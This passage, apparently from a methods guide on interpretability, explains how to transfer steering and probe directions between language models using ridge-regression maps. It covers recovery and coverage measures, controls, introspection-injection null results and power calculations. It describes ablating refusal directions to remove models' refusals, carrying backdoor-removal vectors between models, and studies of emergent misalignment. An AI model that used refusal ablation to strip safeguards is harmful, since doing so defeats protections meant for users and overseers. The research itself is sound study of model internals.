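Even if M and N both pass the probe test and the causal test, each with its own truth direction, the two directions may not correspond. M's direction could track whether a statement is true, while N's direction tracks whether most people would accept it. The two directions would behave alike on simple statements about cities.

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour across many topics that a model develops after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an experiment on two fine-tuned copies of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, one trained on insecure code and one on bad medical advice. In the medical copy, ablating its own misalignment direction reduced misalignment, but ablating the direction found in the insecure-code copy increased it. The two directions weren't interchangeable, even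 though they had the same name and came from the same procedure.

Those copies started from the same parameters, so a researcher could use a vector from one directly in the other. Models from different families share no coordinates, so the researcher runs the same unlabelled text through both models, fits a linear map that predicts N's activations from M's, and applies the map to M's direction to get a carried direction. The researcher then tests the carried direction in N against N's native one. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* reports that simple linear maps can align concept directions in this way and let one model's directions steer another.

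### Fitting the map

For each text, the researcher records an activation $h_M$ in M and $h_N$ in N, for example at the last token. Ridge regression finds the matrix $W$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum \lVert h_N - W h_M - b\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert_F^2 .$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second is $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared entries of $W$, which keeps the map from fitting noise when there are fewer texts than dimensions. The solution is

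$$W = C_{NM}\,(C_{MM} + \lambda I)^{-1},$$

where $C_{MM} = \sum (h_M - \bar h_M)(h_M - \bar h_M)^T$ describes how M's activations vary over the texts, and $C_{NM} = \sum (h_N - \bar h_N)(h_M - \bar h_M)^T$ describes how N's vary with them. The researcher picks the $\lambda$ that predicts best on texts left out of the fit.

Steering directions and probes go through different maps. A steering direction $\delta_M$ is a change in an activation. If M's activation moves from $h_M$ to $h_M + \delta_M$, the predicted activation in N moves by

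$$\delta_N = W_{M\to N}\,\delta_M ,$$

because the offset cancels. A probe $w_M$ is a rule for turning an activation into a score. To apply it to N, the researcher has to translate N's activation into M's space with a map fitted in the reverse direction, and then take the score:

$$w_M^T h_M \approx w_M^T\big(W_{N\to M}\,h_N + b\big) = \big(W_{N\to M}^T\,w_M\big)^T h_N + \text{constant}.$$

The carried probe is $W_{N\to M}^T w_M$, the transpose of the reverse map times M's probe. The constant term adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the AUROC.

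The same vector in M can become very different vectors in N, depending on whether it is a steering direction or a probe. Suppose that M's activations are $(x_1, x_2)$ and that N stores the same two numbers as $(10x_1, x_2)$. The steering direction $(1,1)$ becomes $(10,1)$ in N. The probe $(1,1)$, whose score is $x_1 + x_2$, becomes $(0.1, 1)$, because N's first number has to be divided by ten to give the same score. The cosine between these two vectors is about 0.2. They would be identical if the map only rotated the activations, without changing any lengths.

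*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) set out these two rules, and Sadeghi and Becker tested the effect of using the wrong one. Probes carried into their Gemma model by the transposed reverse map kept 86 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes. Probes carried by the forward map kept between −10 and 17 per cent. The forward map gave the stronger steering effect in all 12 comparisons. A researcher who uses one rule for both probes and steering could easily conclude wrongly that two models don't correspond.

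### How much of the effect survives

Recovery compares the carried direction with the native one:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0},$$

where $E_0$ is the behaviour without the direction. If N refuses 2 per cent of harmless requests without steering, 66 per cent with its native direction and 45 per cent with the carried one, recovery is 43/64, or 67 per cent. The ratio means little when the native effect is small, so a model whose own direction doesn't work can't serve as the receiving model.

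Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, ran the largest of these tests. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, giving 110 ordered pairs. The refusal direction was the difference between the mean activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They added it to the receiving model and counted refusals on 64 new harmless requests. They also carried over a sentiment probe and a correctness direction, used to choose among several answers. They tested the correctness direction on TruthfulQA and ARC, a set of school science questions.

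They repeated the test with maps fitted on different texts. "Task prompts" are unlabelled texts of the kind the direction works on. For refusal, these were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, none of which were used to define or test the direction. The table gives the average recovery in per cent.

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 mathematics problems | 2 | −66 | 15 |
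| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54 | 16 | 77 |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88 | 73 | 82 |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102 | 88 | 98 |
| Task prompts alone | 101 | 87 | 99 |
| Ordinary questions, with a random direction from the first model | 0 | −149 | −3 |

The negative values arise because $E_0$ for the correctness direction is the model's normal accuracy. Using a useless direction to choose answers gives random answers, which are less accurate than the model's normal ones.

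The 95 per cent interval for refusal is 37 to 70 per cent with ordinary questions and 99 to 106 per cent with task prompts, so the choice of text matters. Random directions drawn in the receiving model recovered at most 1 per cent of the refusal effect, as did the carried random direction in the last row. The effect is therefore specific to the refusal direction. Sixteen harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to raise the average to 102 per cent, although the weakest of 500 such runs reached only 44 per cent.

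Armstrong and colleagues measured the recovery of 102 per cent at one strength per model, the smallest of five at which the native direction made the model refuse half of the harmless requests. This figure doesn't mean that the carried direction is better than the native one. At twice the typical strength, the native direction produced refusals on 88 per cent of the requests and the carried one on 80 per cent. Over the whole range of strengths, recovery was 95 per cent with task prompts and 67 per cent without them.

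Ablation was harder to carry over. When Armstrong and colleagues added task prompts, its recovery rose only from 71 to 82 per cent. They had carried a direction from one layer and removed it from every layer, and it fitted the other layers less well. When they carried a separate direction for each layer, recovery was 101 per cent. In Phi-3-mini, task prompts lowered the recovery of single-direction ablation to between 4 and 13 per cent. This happened because they scale all activations to length 1 before fitting a map. Phi-3-mini's own direction also fails to remove refusal after that scaling, and the carried direction closely matched it.

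### Coverage

The mathematics problems produced a nearly useless map because they hardly vary in the way that harmful and harmless requests differ. A regression can't learn what a change in M corresponds to in N if the texts never contain that change. In this situation, the ridge penalty shrinks the unknown part of the map towards zero. Coverage is the share of a direction's length that remains after this shrinking:

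$$c = \frac{\lVert S\,\delta_M\rVert}{\lVert \delta_M\rVert}, \qquad S = C_{MM}\,(C_{MM}+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

If the texts vary by a total of $s_i$ along a principal axis, $S$ multiplies the direction's component along that axis by $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$. This factor is 0.99 where $s_i$ is 99 times $\lambda$, and zero where the texts don't vary. A direction with half its squared length along an axis with factor 0.99 and half along an axis with factor zero has a coverage of 0.70.

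Armstrong and colleagues prove that coverage limits the error, provided that the two models correspond linearly. Suppose that $h_N = A h_M + b$ plus noise, both on the texts used for the map and on the prompts that define the direction. On average, the native direction is then $A\delta_M$, and the map comes out as $AS$ instead of $A$. The carried direction is $AS\delta_M$, so the two differ by

$$A(I-S)\,\delta_M = \lambda A\,(C_{MM}+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta_M .$$

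Along each axis, $S$ keeps a share $k$ of the direction and loses $1-k$. Since $k^2 + (1-k)^2$ is at most 1, the part lost has a length of at most $\lVert\delta_M\rVert\sqrt{1-c^2}$. The matrix $A$ can lengthen that part by at most its largest stretching factor, $\lVert A\rVert$. The angle $\theta$ between the carried and native directions therefore satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert\delta_M\rVert}{\lVert A\delta_M\rVert} \ge 1.$$

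At a coverage of 0.995, the angle is at most 6 degrees if $\kappa = 1$ and at most 30 degrees if $\kappa = 5$, meaning $A$ stretches some other direction five times as much as this one. At a coverage of 0.88, there is no limit if $\kappa$ is above about 2.1. Nobody can calculate $\kappa$ without knowing $A$, so the result is more useful for explaining why coverage matters than for predicting the outcome for a given pair.

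As expected, average coverage of the refusal direction rose from 0.46 with mathematics problems to 0.88 with ordinary questions, 0.96 with similar prompts from other datasets, and 0.995 with task prompts. Runs with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99 per cent of the effect on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4 per cent. But for the map fitted on ordinary questions, coverage did not predict which pairs of models did well (the correlation was −0.05). Researchers can therefore use coverage to judge whether the text is suitable, but not to determine which two models correspond.

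Coverage also depends on the format of the texts, not just their topic. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, yet recovery on ARC was only 16 per cent. The correctness direction applies to a question followed by a proposed answer, and those 600 texts had no proposed answers.

The same reasoning explains some earlier failures. A map fitted on one of nine subject areas explained 48 per cent of the variation in N's activations on new texts from that area. On the other eight, it predicted worse than guessing the average activation. One map fitted on all nine areas did nearly as well in each area as the map fitted on that area alone. Poor coverage may also be why steering by language transferred badly for some languages in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. In Gemma-2-2B, the native Bulgarian–English direction had an accuracy of 0.31 and the one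 carried from Gemma-2-9B had 0.01. Steering transferred better for languages that are common in English-centred web text.

Coverage is computed only from M's activations and the penalty, so it gives almost no information about N. A coverage of 1 would show that the map had the data to find a matching direction in N, but not that N has one. Unsuitable text could then no longer explain a low recovery.

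### Family and size

When the map included task prompts, transferred directions recovered an average of 102 per cent of the native refusal effect, both within and across model families. The direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B, and the reverse transfer recovered 96 per cent. When the map used only ordinary questions, average recovery was 58 per cent within families and 53 per cent across them. Recovery also depended more on the receiving model, ranging from 12 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B to 81 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

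The size of the source model still mattered on ARC. Every source model with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86 per cent or more with task prompts, while the two smallest ranged from −25 to 89 per cent, depending on the receiving model. Small models are poor at science questions, and mapping a weak correctness direction into another model does not strengthen it. A small model could therefore supply a refusal direction for a large one, but could not reliably supply a direction for a task it can hardly do.

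*VERS* (2026) extends the size range within one family, using ridge maps to carry a steering direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters into larger ones with up to 235 billion. At every size, the direction shortened the models' written reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt. The steering strength was tuned in each model to match the small model's reduction in reasoning length as closely as possible, so similar reductions across sizes are partly a result of the design. An attempt to reuse a more complicated reading tool, which describes activations in words and reconstructs them from the text, only partly succeeded.

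### Probes carry over better than steering

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia, with no task prompts. They carried directions for truthfulness and sentiment between their three models. Probe figures in the table are percentages of the native probe's AUROC above 0.5. Steering figures are percentages of the native steering effect at the same side effect on neutral text.

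| From and to | Truth, probe | Truth, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama to Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen to Llama | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma to Llama | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

Directions carried into another model kept 81 to 91 per cent of their performance as probes and 44 to 93 per cent of their effect in steering. Steering kept less than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count a role as shared if the direction kept at least 80 per cent, and as not shared if it kept less than 50 per cent. By that rule, nine cases are inconclusive because steering falls between the two thresholds. Two sentiment cases count as shared in both roles, and truthfulness from Llama to Gemma counts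 as shared only for the probe.

The gap between probes and steering is probably smaller than the table suggests, because AUROC has a ceiling. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.97 means that the two classes lie 2.66 standard deviations apart. Losing a third of that separation still leaves an AUROC of about 0.90, which keeps 84 per cent of the original margin above chance. Measured by separation, the carried probes kept 65 to 79 per cent and beat steering in nine of 12 cases. The 12 cases come from only three models, so they are far from independent.

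Part of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variation on neutral text but only 13 to 47 per cent on the truth and sentiment texts. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that adding such texts would help. Without task prompts, they got 54 per cent for refusal, which is well within the range that Sadeghi and Becker found for steering, so the two studies' results are closer than their headline figures.

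The difference in means is the better direction to carry for testing steering, and the covariance-adjusted probe is better for testing detection. Within each model, the best probe was not the best steering direction, and for truthfulness it had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of the difference in means. When a covariance-adjusted probe direction was carried into another model and used to steer truthfulness, it reached 15 to 56 per cent of the native effect, less than the carried difference in means in every pair. Gemma's difference in means detects truthfulness poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.60, but it steers Gemma, and it steered Llama and Qwen at 62 and 69 per cent of their native effects.

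A carried direction needs to be tested, because its cosine with the native direction can be a poor guide to its effect. For sentiment, the directions carried into Gemma produced 72 and 70 per cent of the native steering effect, although their cosines with Gemma's own direction were −0.17 and −0.02. Most of the length of Gemma's own direction seems to lie in dimensions that have little to do with sentiment.

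### Less favourable results

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction reduced "code spillover" (code appearing in other answers) by 21 to 51 points, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect in three of the four models. Directions carried between models through ridge maps reduced spillover by 13 to 46 points, but random and orthogonal directions did about as well. Syed therefore concludes that the effect isn't specific to the carried directions.

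Without the controls, these results would have looked like a successful transfer. Spillover is also easy to reduce by accident, since a push that disrupts a model may stop it writing code. Disruption is much less likely to make a model politely refuse harmless requests, which may be one reason Armstrong and colleagues' random controls stayed near zero. Syed's models had at most about 3 billion parameters, but Armstrong and colleagues' two smallest receiving models recovered 97 and 102 per cent of their refusal effect, so size alone seems unlikely to explain the difference.

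Agarwal's *Cross-architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026) covers 20 ordered pairs drawn from five models. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal found that steering transfers for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and less well in smaller ones. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the success rate was 71.0 per cent with carried directions, 68.0 per cent with native ones and 65.7 per cent for the baseline. The advantage of carried directions was not statistically significant ($p = 0.14$). If the baseline is the rate without steering, carried directions raised success by 5.3 percentage points and native ones by 2.3. Recovery would then be 230 per cent, mainly because the native effect was so small. These averages are weak evidence either for or against transfer.

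Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly, then applied it to a second model. Across 14 models, the transferred probe was right 66 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 55 per cent with shuffled labels, but always choosing the more common outcome gave 62.9 per cent, so the gain over that baseline was about 3 points. Usama and Chang mention no fitted map in the method section, so it is unclear how they applied a probe built for a model of one width to a model of another. The probe may also have detected how hard a question is, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

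Usama and Chang then ablated the correctness information. This changed 1.5 per cent of answers on the only five questions that all 14 models could answer, and 5.5 per cent on the 224 questions that at least ten could answer. They conclude that models share information about correctness without using it to answer. That is plausible, but removing a signal for "this answer is probably right" needn't change the answer even in a model that uses the signal, for example to set how confident it sounds. The experiment does show that a probe's success when carried to another model is little evidence that either model uses the information. The same limit applies to Armstrong and colleagues' correctness and sentiment results, because they never used those directions to steer a model.

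### Does the map test the correspondence or build it?

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) carried steering vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour) from one model to another, using maps trained on each task's own data. This makes it hard to tell whether the two models already corresponded or whether the map learned to connect M's refusal direction to N's. A map fitted on neutral text doesn't have this problem.

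For a difference in means, the concern can be made exact. Because the map is linear,

$$W\delta_M = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}(W h_M) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}}(W h_M).$$

The right-hand side is the difference between the map's average predictions for N on harmful and harmless prompts. If those predictions are accurate, the carried direction must be close to N's native one, whatever M does with the information. Harmful and harmless requests use different words, so word counts might predict the difference fairly well even without M.

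Armstrong and colleagues ran several controls that bear on this.

| Control | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out all task prompts | 54% of the refusal effect | Much of the correspondence doesn't depend on task prompts |
| Take the added prompts from other datasets | 88% | The map isn't limited to one collection of prompts |
| Leave out the ordinary questions | 101% | Task prompts alone are enough for refusal |
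| Find N's direction from 16 of the same prompts per class, with labels | 97% | M isn't needed to find the refusal direction |
| Use the main axis of variation in N on 256 prompts per class | 97% | The prompts almost determine the direction by themselves |

Armstrong and colleagues regard the transfer of refusal as evidence that the mechanism corresponds across models. The 54 per cent result supports this, since random directions carried through the same map recovered nothing. The rise to 102 per cent adds less support because the refusal direction is already the main difference among the task prompts in N. A map that predicts N's activations on those prompts will therefore tend to produce that direction.

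The random controls are inconclusive because Armstrong and colleagues carried random directions only through the map fitted on ordinary questions. A map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts might turn even a random direction into something close to N's refusal direction or its opposite. Carrying random directions through that map would show whether it does.

The evidence is better for correctness and sentiment. On ARC, the carried direction had a recovery of 88 per cent, compared with −14 per cent for the main axis of variation in N's activations for the candidate answers. For sentiment, the carried direction was about as accurate as the native probe, while a direction built in N without labels was 22 points less accurate than the probe. The labels came only from M, and the unlabelled prompts were not enough on their own to identify either concept. M's activations must therefore have contained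 information about correctness and sentiment in a form that a linear map could carry into N.

General measures of similarity can't replace these controls. One such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two models arrange the same texts. Armstrong and colleagues report a CKA score of 0.84, which fell to 0.01 when the texts were mismatched. But Usama and Chang found that untrained networks scored 0.864 with one another, higher than the 0.612 for trained ones. The mismatched-text test rules out chance agreement, but not agreement that comes from the input and the architecture.

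To test the truth direction in M and N, the researcher can fit one map on ordinary text and a second on ordinary text plus unlabelled true and false statements from datasets outside the test. As controls, the researcher should send twenty random directions from M through both maps at the same strength as the truth direction. A third map, from word counts to N's activations, shows how much of the recovery depends on having a language model as the source. The researcher should report coverage and recovery together for every map. High recovery through the first map, with controls near zero, is the best evidence that the directions corresponded before the researcher chose any task prompts. If recovery is high only through the second map, and the word-count map does equally well, the experiment shows that N has a truth direction but not that M's direction corresponds to it.

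## When the second model disagrees

Suppose steering along a truth direction changes model M's answers, but the same procedure has no effect in a second model, N. Either N lacks the mechanism, or N has it and the test failed to detect it. Six questions help distinguish these two cases.

| Question | What may have gone wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Does N show the behaviour? | N rarely does the thing that the direction should control | Use another task or another model |
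| Does a probe read the property in N? | N doesn't know the facts, or the probe had too few examples | Use easier statements, and more of them |
| Does a direction known to work steer N? | The code leaves the activations unchanged, or the push is too weak | Repair the set-up before testing anything else |
| Did the search cover layers, token positions and strengths? | The researcher reused M's settings | Sweep all three on separate prompts |
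| Is the steered output still coherent? | The push damaged the model | Lower the strength, or discard the result |
| Could the sample have detected a weaker effect? | The error bars include effects of a useful size | Add prompts |

This order saves work because adding prompts won't fix a test at the wrong layer, and no layer will work if N never shows the behaviour.

### Three models that could have misled a study

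Armstrong and colleagues give several real cases, because they checked each model's own refusal direction before transferring another model's direction into it. A receiving model had to refuse at least half of the harmful requests without steering, and its own direction had to raise refusals of harmless requests by at least 30 percentage points. The last three columns show, by relative depth, the highest share of harmless requests each model refused at any of five steering strengths.

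| Model | Harmful requests refused without steering | Depth 0.25 | Depth 0.5 | Depth 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9% | 5% | 20% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 89% | 100% | 100% | 63% |

Mistral-7B hardly refuses anything, so there was little refusal for a direction to switch on. A study that used it as its only second model would probably have concluded that refusal directions don't exist outside the first family. Armstrong and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", so a model that declines in other words would also score low, and checking the behaviour therefore includes reading some of the answers. Mistral-7B does seem to have the relevant information. When refusal directions were transferred between models through maps fitted on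 ordinary questions, those from each source model, including Mistral-7B, recovered on average at least 28 per cent of the receiving models' own effect, while random directions recovered nothing.

A researcher who steered every model at half depth would have made a different mistake with Qwen2.5-72B, reporting that the refusal direction disappears as Qwen models grow. Half depth worked perfectly in Qwen2.5-7B, but in Qwen2.5-72B the model's own direction produced no refusals there at any strength. At three quarters depth, the larger model refused every harmless request. No single depth would have tested all the models fairly, since steering fails at three quarters depth in Llama-3.1-8B.

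Ablating the refusal direction in Gemma-2-27B removed refusals but also made every response repetitive. Counting only refusals would have misleadingly suggested a clean confirmation that the model relies on this direction. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, wouldn't have caught the problem either, because it flagged 91 per cent of the repetitive responses as unsafe. Armstrong and colleagues excluded Gemma-2-27B from the ablation results under a rule that at most half of a model's responses may be degenerate, meaning shorter than three words or with fewer than 30 per cent distinct words. They added the rule after the main run, which is normally a reason for suspicion, but they also report the results with Gemma-2-27B included. Including it lowers the recovery of carried directions fitted with task prompts from 82 to 75 per cent.

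The choice of task can produce a false negative too. Llama-3.2-1B answered 37 per cent of the ARC science questions correctly on its own and 34 per cent when its correctness direction was used to choose the answer. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 30 and 73 per cent. Someone who used only ARC would have concluded that a model this small has no correctness direction, but a more likely explanation for the ARC result is that the model lacks the science knowledge.

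Preprocessing can also hide a mechanism, as it did in Phi-3-mini. The model still refused 81 per cent of harmful requests when the ablated direction was computed from its own rescaled activations, compared with 13 per cent when the direction was computed from its raw activations.

### A positive control has to test the whole chain

A simple positive control for steering is to use a direction for something obvious, such as a topic or the language of the answer, at the same layer and on the same tokens as the real test. If the answer is then about cats, for example, or in French, the code is changing the activations and the changes reach the output.

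In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) usually steered models only while the models read the end of the prompt, and not while they wrote the answer. In Gemma-3-27B this had no effect even on neutral prompts such as "tell me something", so for that model they steered the generated text as well. Without the check on neutral prompts, they might have attributed Gemma's lack of response to the model rather than to their steering procedure.

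A push that passes the control may still be too weak for the real test, because it can be strong enough to change the topic but not to produce a subtler effect.

### Zero out of 216

One null result failed at several of these points even though its controls looked fine. It comes from tests of introspective report, which check whether a model can detect an injected concept. In the original study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. With weaker injections the model usually denied detecting anything, and with much stronger ones it produced garbled text.

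In *Same size, different mind*, the blogger bamdad tried to find the size at which Qwen2.5 models begin to name an injected concept. Six chat models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, each named the concept in 0 of 216 trials. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a version trained for programming, also scored 0 of 216, although other work had reported the effect in that model. The models also reported nothing when bamdad injected a random direction or made no injection. As a positive control, bamdad gave an ideal report to the judge, a language model that graded the answers. The judge graded it correctly, but this control tested only the final step, grading.

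The fault was in an earlier step, the injection itself, which barely affected the output. It changed the model's next-token probabilities by a divergence of 0.012, compared with 0.009 for a random direction. The injection strength came from a separate experiment on coherent steering and was roughly 4 to 18 times weaker than in the original study. bamdad then set the strength to twice the length of the concept's difference in means, as in the original study, and committed to that value before looking at any detection scores. With this change, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B named the concept in 5 of 216 trials, while the chat models still never named it.

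Another blogger, ostegm, tested the same six chat models at several layers and injection strengths and found much more detection. The last column below gives ostegm's net detection, which is the pass rate on trials with an injection minus the failure rate on trials without one. The other columns are from bamdad's corrected run.

| Qwen2.5 chat model | Named the concept | Reported an injected thought | Coherent answers | Net detection (ostegm) |
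|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0% | 13.0% | 0.5% | −34.8 |
| 1.5B | 0% | 2.3% | 16.7% | −12.8 |
| 3B | 0% | 17.6% | 86.1% | +28.4 |
| 7B | 0% | 30.6% | 59.7% | +31.3 |
| 14B | 0% | 2.3% | 89.4% | +41.1 |
| 32B | 0% | 47.2% | 94.4% | −48.8 |

The zeros in the first column have different causes. The two smallest models rarely gave a coherent answer at the corrected strength, so their zeros provide almost no evidence about introspection. The 32-billion-parameter model reported an injected thought in nearly half of the trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one, but it named the wrong concept.

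That model's poor score in ostegm's experiment has another cause. It declined to answer in 43.9 per cent of trials, typically on the grounds that "As an AI" it has no experiences, and the judge counted every such answer as a failure. Excluding these answers raises net detection to +20.0. This correction is not quite fair either, because the model declined in 65 per cent of trials without an injection and 23 per cent of those with one, so the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

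The two bloggers also used different prompts, concepts and grading. ostegm asked whether the model noticed anything unusual about its processing, and a model steered towards "silence" might write about silence without having detected anything. Stricter grading may therefore explain part of the gap.

bamdad's own conclusion is that training for code or chat matters more than size. The evidence for that is thin. If the two 32-billion-parameter models had equal success rates, a split as uneven as 5 to 0 would still occur about 6 per cent of the time. The post gives an interval of 1.4 to 2.8 per cent for the programming model, but an exact calculation for 5 successes in 216 independent trials gives about 0.8 to 5.3 per cent.

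#### What the earlier work had measured

The original report on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, vgel's blog post *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, measured the probability of "yes" instead of sampling answers. vgel first checked that the "cat" direction made the model talk about cats. When vgel then asked about an injected thought, the model answered "no", but its probability of "yes" had risen from 0.15 to 0.52 per cent. *Latent Introspection*, the paper that grew out of the post, covers nine concepts, and there the same plain prompt gave 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. At 0.3 per cent, 216 sampled answers would contain no "yes" about half the time, so a count of zero would be unsurprising under that prompt even with the effect present.

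The prompt also seems to explain a disagreement about a larger model. Singh and colleagues searched over layers and strengths and tried two prompt wordings, but found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. *Latent Introspection* reports that this model was 55 per cent accurate with a plain prompt, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Adding a background document raised accuracy to between 79 and 94 per cent, even when the document was about gardening. In Llama-3.3-70B, however, a document arguing that models can introspect lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, because the model then reported an injection in 97 per cent of the trials without one. A researcher therefore can't assume that the prompt that worked best in the first model will work in the second, and has to repeat the trials without an injection for every prompt.

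*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also concludes that models have more of this ability than they show by default. According to *Latent Introspection*, ablating refusal directions in that work raised Gemma-3-27B's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false positive rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

Agreement between models needs the same scrutiny. Singh and colleagues reproduced the original pattern in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, then added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Both models often reported injections in these trials too, and they still failed to distinguish the two cases when "textual manipulation" was one of the possible answers. They may have detected only that something was odd. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) attributes Llama 3.1 8B's apparent success on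 yes-or-no questions entirely to a general shift in the output probabilities. The same model could still tell which of ten sentences had received an injection, but only when the injections were in early layers. That result is harder to explain by a general bias towards "yes", because the task has ten possible answers.

### How often 64 prompts would miss a weaker effect

Once the set-up works, the researcher has to ask whether the sample could have detected a realistic effect. Half the original effect is a sensible size to plan for, since the original figure often comes from the best of many settings. Let $p_0$ be the rate of the behaviour without steering, $p_1$ the rate with steering, $\bar p$ their average, and $n$ the number of prompts in each condition. The chance of a statistically significant result at the 5 per cent level, called the power, is approximately

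$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|p_1-p_0| - 1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}}{\sqrt{\big(p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big)/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The first row of the table uses Armstrong and colleagues' average refusal rates at a middling strength, and the last uses the error rates that Cho and colleagues found at the two ends of their steering range in Qwen2-7B. The middle rows are invented.

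| Effect in M | Half that effect in N | Power with 64 prompts | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 66% | 2% to 34% | over 99% | 22 |
| 30% to 70% | 30% to 50% | 64% | 93 |
| 30% to 50% | 30% to 40% | 22% | 356 |
| 61% to 52% | 61% to 56.5% | 7% | about 1,900 |

Sixty-four prompts are plenty for testing refusal, where steering turns a rare behaviour into a common one. But if the original effect was 20 percentage points and the effect in the second model is half that, a test with 64 prompts would miss it almost four times out of five.

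The formula treats the steered and unsteered prompts as separate samples. Using the same prompts in both conditions usually increases the power, but the gain depends on how many answers change in the wrong direction. In the third row, the power rises to about 63 per cent if 10 per cent of the answers change in the right direction and none change in the wrong one. It is only about 31 per cent if 20 per cent change in the right direction and 10 per cent in the wrong one.

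Power determines how much a null result should change the researcher's mind. Suppose the researcher thinks N is equally likely to have an effect half as large as M's or no effect. In the third row, a null result from 64 prompts lowers the probability of an effect from 50 to 45 per cent, while one from 356 prompts lowers it to 17 per cent. Both figures assume the right layer and strength. Using more prompts would not have corrected the wrong answer in Qwen2.5-72B at half depth.

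### What each combination of results permits

The probe and the causal test can each hold or fail in N, which gives four outcomes. The conclusions below assume that the researcher has worked through the six questions and that each failure is a clear negative result rather than an inconclusive one.

| Probe | Causal test | Conclusion about N |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | N has a direction that tracks the property and changes the behaviour under the tested conditions |
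| Holds | Fails | N contains the information, but the researcher found no sign that changing it along this direction affects the behaviour |
| Fails | Holds | The direction changes the behaviour, but it may not represent the property |
| Fails | Fails | The finding doesn't hold in N in the form tested |

If the probing result holds in N but the patching result doesn't, N may resemble many of the models in Ma and Rui's work on couplets. A probe could read a rhyme signal at the line break in those models, but patching there had no effect.

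If only the causal test holds in the second model, the control directions and side effects need rechecking, because a general disturbance can produce this pattern. The effect can also be real. In the Gemma model that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the difference in means detected truthfulness poorly but still steered it. In such a case, a better probe might find the property along another direction.

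If both fail, the finding is in serious doubt, but N may still do the task with a mechanism that no single direction captures. The result can also limit how large any effect in N is likely to be. Suppose steering moved M's answers by 20 points and N's by 2, with an interval from −3 to 7 (an interval that narrow takes about 650 prompts per condition). The researcher can then write that any effect in N, at the layers and strengths tested, is probably below 7 points, or about a third of the effect in M. The experiment doesn't support the much stronger claim that N has no truth direction.

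## How many models are enough, and what they show about an untested one

Suppose a truth direction passes every test in both M and N, and the researcher wants to generalize to a third, untested model or to language models in general. The sample size for that claim is the number of models tested, which is two, however many thousand prompts each model answered.

### When every tested model shows the effect

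Let $q$ be the share of models in some population that lack the effect. If the researcher draws $k$ models at random, the chance that all of them show it is $(1-q)^k$. The 95 per cent upper limit on $q$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}.$$

For two models the limit is 78 per cent, so an effect found in both could still be absent from three quarters of models.

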